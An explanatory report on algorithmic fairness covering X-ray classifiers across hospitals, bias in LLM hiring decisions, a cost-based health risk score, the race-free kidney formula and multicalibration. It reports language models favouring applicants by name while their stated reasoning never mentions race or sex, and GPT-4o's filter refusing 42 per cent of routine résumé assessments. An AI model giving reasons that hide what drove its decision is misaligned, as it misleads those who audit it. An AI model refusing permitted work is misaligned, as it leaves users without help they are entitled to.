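| Bethesda, Maryland (SIIM) | 11,582 | not recorded | 28.4% | 0.9% |
| Alicante, Spain | 144,478 | 34.9% | 0.3% | 22.6% |
| Hanoi, Vietnam | 6,354 | 41.2% | 0.7% | 5.1% |

The models that were most accurate in Boston were usually the most accurate elsewhere, but fairness carried over only sometimes. In 5 of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in 3 more the relationship was positive but weak. The correlation between fairness in the two settings ranged from about −0.50 (collapsed lungs, by race and sex combined) to 0.98 (fluid around the lungs, by age).

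An invented example shows how accuracy can carry over while fairness doesn't. The figures are the shares of ill patients that two models miss.

| | Home, younger | Home, older | Elsewhere, younger | Elsewhere, older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 20% | 22% | 30% |
| Model B | 24% | 30% | 28% | 31% |

If the groups are the same size, Model A misses fewer patients overall in both places (20 against 27 per cent at home, and 26 against 29.5 per cent elsewhere). But its gap between groups grows from 0 to 8 points, while Model B's shrinks from 6 to 3. A loss of accuracy that falls mainly on one group changes the overall average only a little, but it can multiply the gap, because the gap is the difference between two similar numbers.

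This happened to one model that Yang and colleagues trained at Stanford and tested in Boston. At Stanford, it wrongly classified ill women and ill men as healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 points for women and only 0.8 for men, which opened a gap of 3.2 points. With equal numbers of each sex, the average rate would have risen by 2.4 points. A developer who had only the Stanford records could not have predicted the gap, because almost all of it came from the move affecting women and men differently.

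Fairness gains can carry over to a new hospital. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) added computer-generated X-rays to the Stanford images before training. When they tested the classifier on the NIH collection, the gap in diagnostic accuracy between the sexes was 44.6 per cent smaller than after training on the original images alone.

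### Whether to prefer models that encode less

A developer usually has to choose a model before seeing the hospitals that will use it. Yang and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing with only the developer's own data, leaving out models that were much less accurate than the best. They tested the choices in 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and demographic attribute. On average, choosing models that encoded the least demographic information led to smaller fairness gaps on outside data than choosing those with the smallest gaps on the developer's data. DANN, which removes such information, had the best average result of the six training methods.

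The evidence is weaker than the published statistics suggest. The paper gives odds of less than one in 10<sup>90</sup> that the advantage over the smallest-gap rule is due to chance, but that figure comes from comparing 1,000 random resamplings of the same 42 results. More resampling would have made the figure even smaller without adding any new patient data. The advantage is also an average over related settings, so it may not hold at a particular hospital.

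In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) had already found a similar pattern with a simpler method. They rotated, stretched and warped the training images, which made it harder for a model to learn a patient's group. Gaps in error rates fell by 5 per cent between races, 14 per cent between age groups and 22 per cent between the sexes.

Theory explains why removing demographic information might help at a new hospital but not at the one where the model was trained. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, start from the idea that a well-trained model keeps demographic information only if it improves predictions. If future patients resemble the training patients, the information will improve predictions for them too, so removing it must make those predictions somewhat worse. Removal can be harmless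 only if the link between group and disease is specific to the training data and does not hold elsewhere.

The link between demographics and disease is often real, and Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that removing all demographic information can then create bias. A model with no such information must flag the same share of each group. Suppose 30 per cent of older patients and 10 per cent of younger ones have a disease. If the model flags 10 per cent of each group, it misses at least two-thirds of the ill older patients. If it flags 30 per cent, it wrongly flags at least a fifth of all younger patients. Whatever share it flags, the two groups' overall error rates add up to at least 20 per cent, the difference between their disease rates.

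In one of their tests, on Dutch census records, full removal widened the gap in error rates from 5 to 31 points and cut the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71. They also found that most of the popular removal methods leave much of the information in place. They suspect that earlier studies saw benefits because the removal had failed.

Parikh and colleagues compare this with a milder requirement, under which a model's outputs must be unrelated to group among people with the same diagnosis. This requirement allows base rates to differ between groups, and it still holds if a disease becomes more common in one group, provided the disease looks the same as before. Enforcing it kept the error gap at 3 points in the Dutch data with almost no loss of accuracy, but widened the gap from 20 to 28 points in the crime data.

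These results limit the Boston advice but don't overturn it. Yang and colleagues chose among models that were still accurate, without requiring them to be free of demographic information, and tested them at other hospitals. The census experiment removed nearly all demographic information and tested the model on people from the same source. A later X-ray experiment, described in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026), falls between the two. It erased most of the age, sex and race information that a simple model could recover from the Stanford images, and gaps between age groups in missed illness shrank. But this was measured on other Stanford patients, so it is little evidence that the improvement would carry over to other hospitals. Choosing the model that encodes less demographic information is a reasonable way to decide between similarly accurate models, but encoding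 less is a poor goal in itself where the attribute affects the disease, as sex does in breast cancer.

### Job applications with company details added

Changing a language model's instructions can be enough to bring a bias back. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés from IT workers and asked whether to interview each person. They changed only the name and pronouns, so that the same résumé seemed to come from a Black or white man or woman. They then measured the gap between groups in how often the model said yes.

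Earlier researchers had found that an instruction not to discriminate removed most of the bias, and it did the same in this study when the prompt was bare. Karvonen and Marks then added details an employer might include: the company's name, a description of its culture copied from its careers page, and the job's location. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10 per cent of applicants. The gaps grew to as much as 12 points, even though the instructions against bias stayed in place. The gap for Mistral Small, a model whose weights anyone can download, rose from 2 points to 11. When GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had to answer only yes or no, each had a racial gap of between 6 and 9 points.

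Where gaps appeared, they favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, and they were smaller for sex than for race. Small changes to the prompt made a large difference. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap came back when the models also had to be selective.

It isn't clear why the instructions stopped working. The gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted the part of Meta's careers page about people "from varied backgrounds", which a model might take as a hint. Loose wording doesn't explain the failure either, since one of the four instructions they tried explicitly forbade discrimination in either direction. The bare prompt may partly have made bias hard to see, because the four downloadable models accepted between 86 and 95 per cent of applicants with it, leaving few close decisions that a name could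 change. With company details, Mistral Small accepted only 40 per cent. However, two of the models still accepted about 80 per cent or more and developed gaps anyway.

Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name and pronouns changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or sex. For one résumé, it described a long military career as a strength under the name Tamika Williams and as a reason for rejection under the name Todd Baker.

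### Editing the model instead of instructing it

Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the models' internal numbers. As in the stereotype experiments, they found directions for race and sex in these numbers, but they then moved every applicant to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction. If the average position along the race direction is 6 for one group and 2 for the other, every applicant is moved to 4. The cruder method of setting every applicant to zero badly damaged one family of models, perhaps because zero was far from any value that those models normally used.

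The edit brought every gap below 2.5 points, and most below 1. The race direction came from prompts that stated people's race or used names that suggested it, but the edit also worked when a résumé had no name and listed an affiliation with a historically Black college. Deleting names would not have removed that clue.

The edit lowered Mistral Small's score on a general knowledge test by 0.1 points and Gemma-3 12B's by 3.7. In the realistic setting, it raised the share of applicants whom Gemma-3 12B accepted from 53.5 to 67 per cent, and lowered Mistral Small's from 39.7 to 32.9 per cent. Nobody knows whether the new decisions were better, because the experiment had no record of who was good at the job. The researchers measured only two races and two sexes, so the edit could have had side effects on other groups. An employer that rents a model over the internet usually can't edit its internal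 numbers.

### Tests of newer models

Later tests mostly find gaps in the same direction, but smaller. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of applications that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.1 points. None of the 13 later models did so, and nine favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no detectable gap by race or sex.

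That is encouraging, but Gao and colleagues used a short prompt that gave the firm's name, the job title and the location, and didn't describe the firm's culture. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet had also looked fair with a short prompt. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues tested seven models on résumés paired with job descriptions. Five of the models favoured women and five favoured Black-sounding names, generally by 3 to 5 points, without giving gender or race as a reason.

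Instructions to avoid bias still do little in some settings. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, by having them score Japanese résumés from 1 to 10. Women scored 0.16 points higher on average than men with the same résumé, and telling the models to ignore sex made no meaningful difference. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the gap, but the placeholder that replaced it triggered GPT-4o's safety filter, and the model refused to assess 42 per cent of the applications.

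The direction of the bias can also depend on what the model is asked. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary for each applicant, and all five gave men higher estimates, by 1 to 2.8 per cent. Some of this gap came from adjectives the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. With identical adjectives, a man's name and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models they tested in the role of an ordinary recruiter. An employer that tested only interview decisions might conclude that its system favoured women, and then use the system's salary estimates to offer them less than men.

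In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 résumés and found little or no bias linked to names. But when they asked a model to choose between two applicants, the order in which it read them affected its choice. They conclude that an organisation should audit the system as it has set it up, including the prompt and the answer format, not just the underlying model.

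### What a test before use has to reproduce

A hospital that plans to use an X-ray model needs to test it on recent images from its own machines and mix of patients, and compare error rates by group. This requires reliable diagnoses for patients in every group. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require outside validation and relied on the developer's own assessment. Their results show why even accurate figures from a developer are not enough.

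An employer can test for bias more easily, because it can change the name on an application and see whether the decision changes, without knowing who would have been good at the job. But the test has to use the same job advert, company text, selectivity, answer format and model version as the real hiring process. It should also measure every output the employer will act on, such as an interview decision, a score or a salary.

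Such a test also needs enough applications. In the GPT-3.5 test, only 5.8 per cent of the pairs received different decisions, and about two-thirds of those favoured the white-sounding name. With 100 pairs, an employer would expect about six differing decisions, four favouring the white-sounding name and two favouring the other, which could easily happen by chance. With 1,000 pairs, the employer would expect about 40 and 18, a difference that would seldom arise by chance.

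Changing names can reveal only biases that someone thinks to look for. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search by having a language model read a sample of applications, suggest features that might matter, and write versions with and without each one. Besides race and sex biases, they found a 4-point preference for Spanish speakers in one hiring model. On loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 points more often. However, changing details on a résumé can't show whether a model recognises good applicants equally well in each group.

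### What monitoring after release adds

A test result applies to one version of a system in one set of conditions, and either can change. A hospital may buy new scanners or start treating older patients. A software company may replace the language model behind a hiring tool. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 favoured white-sounding names by 2.1 points, while its later GPT-4o-mini favoured Black-sounding names by 0.6. A yearly audit like the one New York City requires for some hiring software could miss a change made a month later. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals keep measuring accuracy and patients' outcomes in each group for as long as they use a model.

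Monitoring finds large gaps much sooner than small ones. Suppose a model misses 20 per cent of ill patients in one group and 40 per cent in another. A hospital would need about 80 ill patients from each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. For a gap of 3.2 percentage points, like the one that appeared when the Stanford model moved to Boston, the hospital would need about 2,600 from each. By then the model would have missed about 80 more ill patients in one group than in the other.

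Some of those mistakes would never appear in the hospital's records, because a patient whom the model wrongly labeled healthy may go elsewhere or not return. An employer has even less information because, like a lender, it learns nothing more about the people it rejected. It can track how many applicants from each group get interviews, but those figures also depend on who applied.

Employers and hospitals can avoid some of the harm by testing each change before it takes effect. An employer can repeat the name test whenever it changes the prompt or the vendor updates the model. A hospital can run a new version in the background without showing doctors the results. Amsterdam skipped this kind of background test before its live pilot.

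## A hospital risk score and a kidney formula: changing the target and removing race

A hospital that runs a model in the background compares its predictions with a recorded outcome, so the test is only as reliable as that record. For years, US hospitals used a risk score to choose patients for extra care. The score predicted its target, medical cost, about equally well for Black and white patients, but the US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients.

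Optum, a subsidiary of the health insurance company UnitedHealth Group, sold the score as part of a program called Impact Pro. Hospitals used it to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, scores of this type cover about 200 million people in the United States each year.

### How researchers found the bias

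For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had the score's inputs, target and predictions, whereas outside researchers usually see only a system's decisions. They also had the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The score used one year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict a patient's total medical spending in the next. It did not use race. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3 per cent of scores for the programme, and asked the doctors of everyone else in the top 45 per cent whether it would help them.

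The researchers compared Black and white patients who had the same score. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, higher blood pressure and worse kidney function. The difference in diabetes severity alone implied a 30 per cent difference in death rates.

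When Obermeyer and colleagues compared costs instead of illnesses, Black and white patients with the same score differed little. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent, Black patients cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059. The score was well calibrated for cost, but a Black patient cost $1,801 less per year than a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, though they used emergency departments more. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the likely causes include poor transport, jobs that leave little time for appointments, distrust of doctors, and doctors' own prejudice.

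Comparing selection rates would have misled an auditor. Black patients made up 12 per cent of the records but 17.7 per cent of those the hospital selected automatically, so it selected them about 1.6 times as often as white patients. An auditor who wanted equal selection rates would have concluded that the score favoured Black patients and taken places away from them. They were selected more often because they were much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2 for white patients.

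The researchers estimated how many places Black patients should have had by running a simulation that replaced white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. The Black share of automatic selections rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A real model could not be expected to raise it that much, because the simulation used illnesses that the hospital recorded only after the score was calculated.

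### Three targets for the same patients

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on the same patients, changing only the target. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. For each model, the table shows what share of each outcome came from the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores.

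| Target | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differ little in accuracy, but the Black share of the top group nearly doubles from the first to the last. Even a hospital that cared only about its budget had reason to predict avoidable cost, the target in the middle row, since care-management programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, while increasing spending on things like primary care.

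Doctors did little to correct the score. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking at random among people with similar scores would have made the share 18.3 per cent, and the difference could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have made the share 29.2 per cent.

After finishing the study, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced the target with an index that combined health and cost, and kept the inputs and the training method. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

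We should expect some improvement on that measure because the new target included health. The figure also doesn't show whether any patient became healthier. A count of diagnoses is an imperfect record of illness. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits than white patients, so doctors probably missed more of their conditions, and the true gap may have been wider than measured.

### What happened to the product

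In October 2019, two New York State regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the program did not discriminate or to stop using it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). The company replied that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The model did predict cost well, as designed, but hospitals were using its predictions to decide who needed help.

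Nobody outside the company seems to know whether the correction reached hospitals. Ziad Obermeyer told a US Senate hearing in February 2024 that he had worked unpaid with the company's engineers to rebuild the model, but that it was unclear whether the company was selling the new version or the old one. He added that no company with a similar product had publicly given up using cost predictions in this way, according to the hearing record, the Senate Finance Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care*. In his written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (Obermeyer, 2024), he said that many of the biased algorithms were still in use.

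The Society of Actuaries had already evaluated the ten most widely used scores, including this one, but it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. More tests of that kind would have reassured people without exposing the failure. The committee's chairman was therefore not quite right when he said, in *Wyden Statement at Finance Committee Hearing on AI in Health Care* (Wyden, 2024), that the failure happened because nobody had been watching.

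### Choosing the target as a form of prevention

If the recorded outcome understates one group's needs, calibration and error rates based on it will understate them too. Adjusting the scores until these measures match across groups can't reveal this error, because the scores still predict the wrong outcome. Choosing a better outcome to predict addresses the bias before it enters the model.

Changing the target may also help groups that nobody has measured. Obermeyer points out that poor, rural and less educated patients also get less care than they need. A score that predicts illness should work better for them than one that predicts spending, without the developer having to identify them. Few of the corrections tested in Amsterdam or in the experiments on side effects could do this. But the hospital study compared only Black and white patients, so the wider benefit is an inference.

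A developer also has to notice the problem in time. Cost looked like a sensible target because sick people generally cost more, and the whole industry used it. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) recommends drawing a diagram of what causes what before relying on a model. For the hospital score, the diagram would include access to health care, which affects cost without affecting need and which differs by race. Obermeyer proposes a simpler rule, that developers should not be allowed to say a product predicts "health needs" if it predicts cost. Either step would have led developers to ask whether cost reflected need equally well across races. Answering that question required laboratory results, which did not depend on spending.

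### When the only record is a biased one

Often there is no second record. Courts have records of arrests rather than crimes, and Amsterdam had only its own investigators' opinions of what deserved investigation. An employer that wants to automate hiring has its past decisions about whom to interview. If those decisions were biased, any test that treats them as correct is biased too.

In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure the prejudice in such a record. They used an earlier experiment in which researchers had sent 40,208 invented résumés to 13,371 US job openings and recorded which ones led to callbacks. The applicants were about 30, 50 or 65 years old and had comparable skills and experience, so unprejudiced employers should have called back equal shares of each group. Employers called back 19 per cent of the youngest group and 14 per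 cent of the two older groups combined.

Sariola and colleagues trained models to imitate these decisions and had each model select 16 per cent of applicants, the employers' overall callback rate. They then tried a common correction, randomly deleting rejected older applicants from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate.

They checked the result first against the employers' actual decisions and then against a repaired version of them. To repair the decisions, they estimated each applicant's chance of a callback as a younger and as an older applicant. They then changed some younger applicants' callbacks to rejections, and the same number of older applicants' rejections to callbacks, until the two groups' callback rates were equal. They meant to change the decisions that age had influenced most, but for older applicants the published steps start with those whose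 age made the least estimated difference, which may be a misprint.

A false positive here is an applicant whom the model selects but who is recorded as "no callback". These gaps in false positive rates are for one type of model, a random forest.

| Training data | Record used for checking | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.8 points in favour of younger applicants |
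| Balanced | Original | 3.1 points in favour of older applicants |
| Balanced | Repaired | 4.2 points in favour of younger applicants |
| Repaired | Repaired | 1.7 points in favour of younger applicants |

The second and third rows describe the same model. Balancing slightly overcorrected the bias when measured against the employers' record, but left it in place when measured against the repaired record. For a neural network, the hidden gap was 9.5 points, the source of the paper's figure of about 10 per cent.

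The record matters so much because changing it alters both the number of people wrongly selected and the number rejected, which together determine the error rate. Sariola and colleagues give an example in which a model wrongly selects 30 of 100 rejected younger applicants and 20 of 100 rejected older ones. Suppose that prejudice explains 20 of the younger group's callbacks and 20 of the older group's rejections, and that the model selected 15 people from each of those sets. In the corrected record, the model has wrongly selected 45 of 120 rejected younger applicants and 5 of 80 rejected older ones. The gap grows from 10 percentage points to 31, although the model hasn't changed.

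Ordinary hiring records pose a further problem because the groups differ in more than age. Sariola and colleagues imitated this by resampling the data so that 90 per cent of younger applicants and 10 per cent of older ones spoke Spanish, a skill that employers liked. A neural network trained on balanced data then favoured older applicants by 11 points when measured against the original record, but younger ones by 27 points when measured against the repaired record.

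These results are good evidence that a biased record can hide a model's bias, but weaker evidence about the size of the gap. The experiment justifies making the callback rates equal, but not the choice of which decisions to change, and a different choice would give a different gap. The applicants were fictitious, so nobody knows which of them would have been best at the job. The models also predicted callbacks poorly, with AUROCs below 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing. With matched applicants, an employer can check for bias more simply, without a repaired record, by counting how often the model selects each age group.

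Invented applicants can be used to test hiring for bias because employers judge written applications. In welfare, random checks like those Amsterdam has announced could serve a similar purpose. It is hard to think of an equivalent for arrests.

### A formula that used race

The hospital score was biased even though it never used race. Kidney doctors, by contrast, worried about a formula that explicitly used race.

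Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), roughly the amount of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Measuring GFR directly is slow, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Earlier studies had found that Black participants had more creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured GFR, as *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* explains. The standard equation from 2009 therefore multiplied the estimate by about 1.16 if the patient was Black.

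A new version in 2021 left race out. For a man with more than 0.9 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood, it is:

estimated GFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)<sup>−1.2</sup> × 0.9938<sup>age</sup>

The 2009 equation had the same form, but used 141, −1.209 and 0.993 in place of 142, −1.2 and 0.9938, and then applied a multiplier for race. These results are for a 60-year-old man. An estimate below 60 falls in the range for chronic kidney disease of stage 3 or worse.

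| Equation | Creatinine 1.3 | Creatinine 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, Black patient | 69 | 63 |
| 2009, any other patient | 59 | 54 |
| 2021, every patient | 63 | 58 |

Removing race from the kidney formula can move a Black man with a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL into the range for kidney disease and a white man with a creatinine of 1.3 mg/dL out of it.

### Where the errors went

The simplest way to remove race would have been to drop the multiplier and give everyone the figures in the middle row. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* estimates that this would have put another 981,038 Black adults in the range for kidney disease, raising their rate from 5.8 to 10.4 per cent. The 2021 equation instead uses a single curve, fitted to data from all patients, that runs between the two old ones. According to *Updated US Prevalence Estimates for Chronic Kidney Disease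 Stage and Complications*, which used different survey data, the new equation raised the share of Black adults with a result below 60 from 7.1 to 9.9 per cent and lowered the share among everyone else from 7.5 to 5.9 per cent. More than 5 million adults changed stage. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* reports the same pattern in Amsterdam among residents of Ghanaian and African Surinamese origin and their neighbours.

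A single equation fitted to two groups that differ tends to give wrong estimates for both. *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney tests for people with diabetes, finds that the 2021 equation slightly overestimates kidney function in people who are not Black and underestimates it in Black people. The 2009 equation was more accurate for people who are not Black.

The size of the accuracy loss for Black patients is less certain. In an English study of people with moderate kidney disease, *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, the 2021 equation was less accurate for Black participants than for white participants. But removing the multiplier from the older equation did not significantly reduce its accuracy for Black participants. Either the multiplier fits Black people in England less well than those in the American data, or the study was too small to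 detect the loss.

### Diagnosis and the transplant list

The same shift has different consequences at different levels of kidney function. Near 60, a low estimate may lead to an unnecessary diagnosis, and a high one may delay treatment. Near 20, the shift affects access to a transplant, because US patients start building up waiting time only when their GFR falls to about that level. Under the old equation, a Black patient got an estimate of 21 when anyone else with the same creatinine, age and sex would have got 18, and so the disease had to get worse before the patient could start building up waiting time.

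In June 2022, the network that runs US organ transplantation required its hospitals to use race-neutral estimates of kidney function for new patients, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. Hospitals also had to recalculate waiting time for Black patients already on the list. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* examined one hospital where 274 patients were eligible. By April 2024, 109 of them had received extra waiting time, typically 1.7 years and in one case 21 years. Another 104 received none because their old laboratory results were missing. Of the other 61, nine had died, 26 had already had a transplant and 26 were no longer on the list.

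The formula was only one obstacle to transplants for Black patients. Among people already on the waiting list, 75.9 per cent of white patients and 58.1 per cent of Black patients received a kidney within five years, according to *Identifying when racial and ethnic disparities arise along the continuum of transplant care*.

### Whether removing race was right

The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force in 2020, which reviewed more than 20 approaches and recommended the new equation. Accuracy was one of its six criteria, which also included the consequences for care and a focus on patients, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*.

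One argument for the change is that race was a crude stand-in for whatever raises creatinine. Someone with one Black parent got the whole multiplier or none of it, depending on how their race was recorded. A second argument is that the old equation's errors were more harmful, because overestimating a Black patient's kidney function delayed a transplant for someone who already had worse access to one.

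The argument against the change is that it made estimates less accurate for most patients so that the formula would look fairer. It may also lead to some Black patients getting an unnecessary diagnosis or too low a dose of a drug. The European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine still supports the 2009 equation without the values for Black patients, partly because Europe has fewer Black patients. This keeps estimates accurate for the majority, but it gives a Black man with a creatinine of 1.4 a result of 54, which is further from his old result than the American compromise is.

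The argument for removing race is strong for the transplant list, where a few points of estimated kidney function can delay a patient by years. It is weaker around an estimate of 60, where people who changed stage had complications about as often as those in neighbouring groups who did not. In both cases, the 2021 equation redistributes error rather than removing it. If the same creatinine level reflects different kidney function in two groups, a formula that uses only creatinine, age and sex must be wrong for at least one of them.

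Removing the error requires new information. The hospital researchers supplied it by replacing a record of spending with a record of illness. If a hospital used the new target with the same number of places, some would go to Black patients instead of white ones, but laboratory tests indicated that these Black patients were sicker. For the kidney formula, the new information could come from cystatin C, a protein in the blood whose level depends much less on race. Charles, Lewis and colleagues (2024), of the National Kidney Foundation, report in their overview of how the equations developed that the task force recommended using it more widely.

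If cystatin C corrects the cause of the problem, using it should reduce the error against directly measured GFR in one group without increasing it in the other. The evidence so far is encouraging. The English study found no difference in accuracy between ethnic groups for any equation that used the protein, and *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer* describes the 2021 equations that combine it with creatinine as both more accurate and more equal. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* pooled five tests of combined equations and found an average error of 1.8 units in both Black and non-Black participants. But with so few tests, the plausible range for the average error in Black participants ran from 6.1 units in one direction to 2.6 in the other, and the combined equation without race still overestimated kidney function in people who were not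 Black.

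## Multicalibration: a method that corrects many groups at once

A better target or an extra blood test helps once someone knows which group is at a disadvantage and why. In Amsterdam, nobody at the city had thought to check for bias against parents. Multicalibration is meant for such cases, because it corrects a model for thousands of overlapping groups without the developer having to suspect a problem with any particular one.

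### Fair to each group, unfair to the combination

An auditor who checks sex and race one at a time can miss a large bias. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a rule that selects only Black men and white women. The figures below assume 100 people in each combination of race and sex.

| Selected | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
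| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The rule selects half of each sex and half of each race, but it never selects a Black woman or a white man. If half the people in each combination deserve to be selected, the error rates are also equal for men and women and for the two races. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, whether or not anyone intends it. They found similar patterns when they applied ordinary machine-learning methods to real data. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a follow-up study in 2019 found that models corrected by reweighting and other common methods often passed the tests for single attributes but still treated some combinations very unequally.

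An auditor can remedy this by checking combinations of attributes as well, but ten yes-or-no attributes define 59,049 groups if a group can leave some attributes unspecified, as "women over 60" does. An auditor also cannot demand fairness for every conceivable group, because any model that makes mistakes is unfair to the group of people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a relatively simple rule can pick out.

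Even then, Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst-treated group is as hard as a well-known problem in machine learning that probably no fast method can solve every time. Ordinary learning methods usually work in practice, and they used these to build a training procedure from two programs. One trains a model, and the other searches for the group whose false positive rate is furthest from the average. The first then trains again with a penalty for that gap, and the process repeats. On data about crime in US communities, the procedure roughly equalised false positive rates across all the groups that a weighted sum of 18 protected attributes could define, and the models remained reasonably accurate.

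The procedure gives small groups less protection because it multiplies each gap by the size of the group. A 20-point gap for 5 per cent of the population counts the same as a 2-point gap for half of it.

### Finding an error, correcting it and looking again

Hebert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Multicalibration*, dealt with the same problem for scores. They start from a family of groups, which can overlap and can number in the thousands. A score is multicalibrated if it means what it appears to mean in every one of them:

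share with the outcome, among members of group *c* who score *v* ≈ *v*, for every group *c* in the family and every score *v*

So if women over 60 are in the family, about 30 per cent of the women over 60 who score 30 per cent must have the outcome. The preprint, *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), gives an algorithm for reaching this state from any starting score:

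1. Take a group from the family and a narrow range of scores.
2. Compare the average score of the group's members in that range with the share who had the outcome.
3. If the two differ by more than a chosen tolerance, shift the scores of all those members by the difference.
4. Repeat until no group and range is off by more than the tolerance.

Suppose a hospital's model gives each of 1,000 patients a 30 per cent chance of returning within a month, and the family of groups contains women, men, younger patients and older patients.

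| Scores after each correction | Younger women (200) | Older women (200) | Younger men (300) | Older men (300) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who returned | 50% | 30% | 30% | 10% | |
| Original scores | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0.202 |
| Women | 40% | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.198 |
| Men | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20% | 0.192 |
| Younger patients scoring 40% | 50% | 40% | 20% | 20% | 0.190 |
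| Older patients scoring 40% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 0.188 |
| Younger patients scoring 20% | 50% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 0.185 |
| Older patients scoring 20% | 50% | 30% | 30% | 10% | 0.182 |

The correction for women made the scores of older women worse, much as reweighting for nationality made things worse for parents in Amsterdam. Here a later step corrected the scores of older women, but the side effect raises the concern that the algorithm could keep fixing one group at another's expense forever.

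It can't, because every correction lowers the squared error. The first correction, for example, changed the scores of 400 women, of whom 160 returned and 240 did not. At a score of 0.30, the squared error is 0.7² = 0.49 for each woman who returned and 0.3² = 0.09 for each who didn't, for a total of 100. At the true rate of 0.40, the squared errors are 0.36 and 0.16, for a total of 96. The average over all 1,000 patients therefore falls by 0.004. In general, the fall equals the share of the population whose scores move times the square of the distance they move, which here is 0.4 × 0.1² = 0.004.

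The squared error can't start above 1 or drop below 0, so the corrections must eventually stop. If the hospital ignores errors smaller than 5 points and sets of people smaller than 1 per cent of the population, each correction lowers the squared error by at least 0.01 × 0.05² = 0.000025, so there can be at most 40,000 corrections. Because each correction lowers the squared error, multicalibration also makes the scores more accurate, at least on the records used for the corrections. By contrast, most of the debiasing methods in the experiments on side effects made models less accurate.

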